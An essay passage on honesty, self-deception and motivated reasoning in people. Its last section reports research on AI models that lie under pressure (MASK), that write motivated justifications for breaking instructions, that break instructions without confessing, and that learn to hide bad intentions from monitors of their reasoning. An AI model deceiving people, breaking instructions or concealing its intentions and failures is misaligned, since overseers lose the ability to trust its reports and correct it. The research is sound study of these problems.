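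His method is more interesting than his refutation. To predict when he will arrive, he stops trying to be on time and pictures a calm version of himself carrying out the plan. Wanting to arrive at noon helps him think of shortcuts but makes his forecast less accurate, so he keeps the wanting separate from the forecasting. He argues that nobody can be honest without some separation like this. But his evidence is his own recollection. Arrival times are also an easy case, because he can check his forecast against a clock within the hour, while Errol's friend has no similar check on whether she likes his pictures.

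### How strict should the rule be?

Hoffman's case for strict honesty rests on habit. When he wants something from other people, the plans that occur to him work by giving them reasons, and hiding information feels like an unnatural constraint. He thinks this makes him worse at manipulation but better at evaluating arguments and at long-run cooperation. In Kant's example, a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his victim is at home. Hoffman has no objection if a lie occurs to you in that situation, but he wouldn't want you to become the kind of person to whom lies readily occur. He allows that honesty matters much less when the authorities are the murderers.

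In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky (2018) looks for a rule that allows such exceptions. Consistently refusing to answer is enough for many awkward questions, much as a reader had suggested to Christiano. That fails if you are sheltering a fugitive, because the person asking doesn't expect a refusal. Yudkowsky proposes lying only where an unusually honest person would, and answering truthfully when people ask in which circumstances you would lie.

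Strict honesty is harder for some people than for others. An engineer might be so fascinated by his product that his enthusiasm alarms interviewers. There may be a truthful answer that also sounds normal, but he has only a few seconds to find it. If he has forbidden himself to lie, he also has a motive to convince himself that he is only moderately interested. One defender of honesty suggested preparing a good answer in advance, but that helps only with questions the engineer can foresee.

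In 2025 a LessWrong writer concluded the opposite, that people should lie whenever the expected consequences favour it, counting damage to their reputation and to any trust that really exists. The writer also turned Grace's trade-off into a programme of self-improvement. Once people have learned to lie, they should review their beliefs and drop the ones they held only to keep their friends, hiding the change from those friends if necessary. The writer thought that someone unwilling to hide the result could not carry out the review properly.

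The trouble is that liars want to believe their lies will do more good than harm. One commenter described a habit of hiding unflattering facts because other people would draw the wrong conclusions from them, so hiding the facts supposedly gave people a more accurate picture. The habit required a great deal of lying. Others pointed out that people with poor social skills, whom the advice was meant to help, have trouble noticing when their lies are failing.

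The writer replied that trust is no safer, since honest people can be mistaken or self-deceived, and that a community should build its knowledge on checking. This supports checking claims, but honest people can do that too, and they have less to check. The objection is weaker against a much narrower permission to tell polite lies that don't affect what the listener will do, such as praising a host's curtains.

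### Is a self-deceived speaker deceiving anyone?

In a 2019 LessWrong debate, one participant wanted a word for statements that make listeners' predictions worse when the speaker knew enough to avoid this and resists correction. The word would cover a frightened citizen in Orwell's *1984* who insists that the country has always had the same enemy, but not someone who mistakenly thinks that 57 is prime and says "oops" on seeing that it is 3 × 19. Another participant answered that "self-deception" already covers such cases, since it identifies where the deception began without implying that nobody else was harmed.

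That seems right, since a speaker can mislead everyone who listens without lying. It is harder to decide how severely to judge such a speaker. One participant thought deliberate lying was rare among the people they knew and deserved serious consequences, because you can't believe a liar who promises to reform. The same participant thought that rationalising was normal, that stopping took many skills learned over a long time, and that treating every instance as an emergency would exhaust people.

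People also risk mistaking legitimate reasons for rationalisations. The same participant had argued with a colleague about whether everyone should help keep their office clean or whether it should be someone's job. Motives may have affected both positions, but each also had legitimate reasons, and it took days of conversation to separate the reasons from the motives. A critic replied that people choose convenient assumptions for the same reasons that they choose convenient conclusions. No doubt they sometimes do, but an accuser may also find it convenient to call an opponent's argument a rationalisation.

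A harsh norm against rationalising would also give people a reason not to notice that they were doing it. The manager's board could penalise her self-deception only if the board recognised it. It could more easily penalise her for refusing to look at last year's schedules, because other people can observe resistance to correction. She could also avoid that penalty by looking, whatever her motives were.

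### Changing one's mind too slowly

Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, discusses people who fear that changing their minds will make them look unreliable. In one example, Bob says in January that there is a 75 per cent chance of a recession by the summer. By February he believes 50 per cent. If he says so, he admits that his first forecast looks bad and gives up the credit he would get if the recession came. If people judge both his old forecast and his new one, his best answer is in between, so he says 70. Anyone who knows the pattern can predict that his number will keep falling, which should not be possible with an honest forecaster.

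Suppose Bob's embarrassment grows with the square of the gap between his new number and his old one, and with the square of the gap between his new number and what he believes. If he expects people to mind inconsistency four times as much as error, his best answer is 70.

Christiano considers several remedies.

- People could judge Bob on all his forecasts together and ignore the changes between them. This removes the penalty for moving, but it discards useful information, and Bob must trust everyone else to ignore the changes too.
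- They could make explicit predictions about how other people's beliefs will change. Christiano concedes that this would not literally work.
- They could disapprove of sluggish updating. Christiano fears that Bob would then stop updating altogether, since a forecast that never moves can't move too slowly.

Disapproval would also penalize honest forecasters. Christiano imagines an event that, if it is coming, has a 1 per cent chance each day of giving some sign. Each day without a sign should lower the forecast slightly, so the odds halve about every 70 days. A perfectly honest forecaster would therefore seem slow to update for months. Christiano would rather remove the original incentive than balance it with another one.

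Bob says he is 70 per cent sure when he knows he is only 50 per cent sure, so he is lying. A ban on such lies might make him honest, or might make him actually feel about 70 per cent sure. One critic of Christiano's remedies recalled a financial firm that dismissed anyone it caught lying, even about a probability. The firm had no trouble with people like Bob, but subtler distortions remained, and some developed in reaction to the firm's virtues. This is one person's memory of one employer, but it is what we would expect from Christiano's 2016 argument.

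### Rewards, bets and privacy

The most direct remedy is to reward the flattering claim less, which weakens the motive for both lying and self-deception. Forecasters do something like this when they give credit for published reasoning as well as for accuracy. Bob can then earn respect by explaining what changed his mind. *Irrationality is Socially Strategic* (Valentine, 2026) generalises the idea, arguing that bad reasoning that resists correction is nearly always part of a solution to some social problem, so people need another solution to that problem.

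A small group can stop rewarding flattering claims, but people outside it still control most of the rewards. In *The elephant in the brain*, Christiano (2018) reviewed Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson's book about hidden motives, calling it the "most cheerfully cynical book" he had read. Simler and Hanson find self-serving motives behind charity, education, politics and religion. If they are right, the group's members will still want to impress people outside it.

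Bets don't change the social reward, but they make errors cost more money. Suppose Bob receives €100, minus €100 times the square of his forecast's error. If he believes 50 per cent, he expects €75 if he says 50 and €71 if he says 70. The bet therefore makes him honest only if he values appearing consistent at less than €4. If Bob sincerely believes 70 per cent when 50 is right, he also loses €4 on average, but he doesn't know it and has to learn it from his results. The debaters' bias about facts did not shrink when the prize rose tenfold, which suggests that a single bet may teach people little.

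Privacy weakens the motive Grace described for avoiding information one would have to report. If the manager may stay silent, she can plan around the real figure. Suppose the board takes her silence to mean that prospects are average, and that this is worth 5 units to her. Silence is then better for her than self-deception, which gains her 4. However, if managers with good news always speak up, the board will learn that silence means bad news. To prevent this, managers would sometimes have to withhold good news too, as Yudkowsky's consistent refuser does.

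Zarncke (2026), in *The Friendly Telepath Problems*, distinguishes between hiding things from others and hiding them from yourself, and defends some of both. His "telepaths" are ordinary people who can partly read your intentions. He argues that they can rely on your feelings only because you can't rewrite them at will, and that not knowing your own motives helps keep you from changing them. A commenter objected that this makes irrationality useful, when you can know that you could break a commitment and still keep it as a matter of policy. Zarncke accepted that his account was too simple and put more weight on habit, which is too slow to change mid-conversation. If habit is enough, cooperation doesn't require self-deception, and his advice to be clear about commitments but private about details supports the manager's right to silence.

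### Honest AI systems that say false things

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed standards for AI systems that make statements to people. They distinguished honesty, saying what one believes, from truthfulness, saying what is true. A system that has learned a false claim from its training data can repeat it honestly, so an honesty standard alone would leave developers free to build systems with convenient false beliefs. A truthfulness standard would also cover false statements that a system believes. It wouldn't require anyone to find out what the system believes, but someone would have to decide what is true.

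The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. The researchers give a language model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, for example by assigning it a job in publicity. They also ask about the same fact in neutral conditions and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They test honesty by comparing the pressured statement with this belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many contradicted their neutral answers under pressure.

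This design can detect a lie but not self-deception. If a developer trains a model to praise a product and also penalises it whenever its praise contradicts its neutral answers, training can remove the contradiction by making the praise more sober or the neutral answers more flattering. Either change would raise the honesty score, but the second would also lower accuracy, mainly on questions about the product, so the developer would have to check both scores to tell which change had occurred.

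Howe and Carroll studied something closer to motivated reasoning in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025). They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to give models certain tendencies, then gave them instructions that conflicted with those tendencies. The models often wrote plausible justifications for breaking the instructions and played down the possible harm. Most of the leading reasoning models could recognise these justifications as motivated, but smaller models used as judges missed some of them and were occasionally persuaded. The models reasoned towards conclusions that past rewards had shaped, but they had no human audience to impress, so the parallel with Christiano is only partial.

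In work published in December 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a "confession", a report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure did not reduce the reward for the answer. On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of failures that went unconfessed is higher. It would be about 22 per cent if the model broke its instructions a fifth of the time.

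For a person, this would be like letting the manager tell the board the real figure without losing standing, which removes a reason to hide the truth, including from oneself. Other research has found that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning can teach it to conceal them. But a model can confess only the failures it can recognise, so confession offers little protection if training has already distorted the model's judgement.

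All these comparisons assume that a model has beliefs stable enough to distort. Consistent answers to differently worded neutral questions are some evidence of such beliefs. But the model could also have learned to repeat an answer while information elsewhere in the model contradicts it. Pinker would call that self-deception only if the accurate information also controlled what the rest of the system could learn. Mele's account would require that a motive biased how the system handled the evidence, and it is unclear whether a history of rewards counts as a motive.
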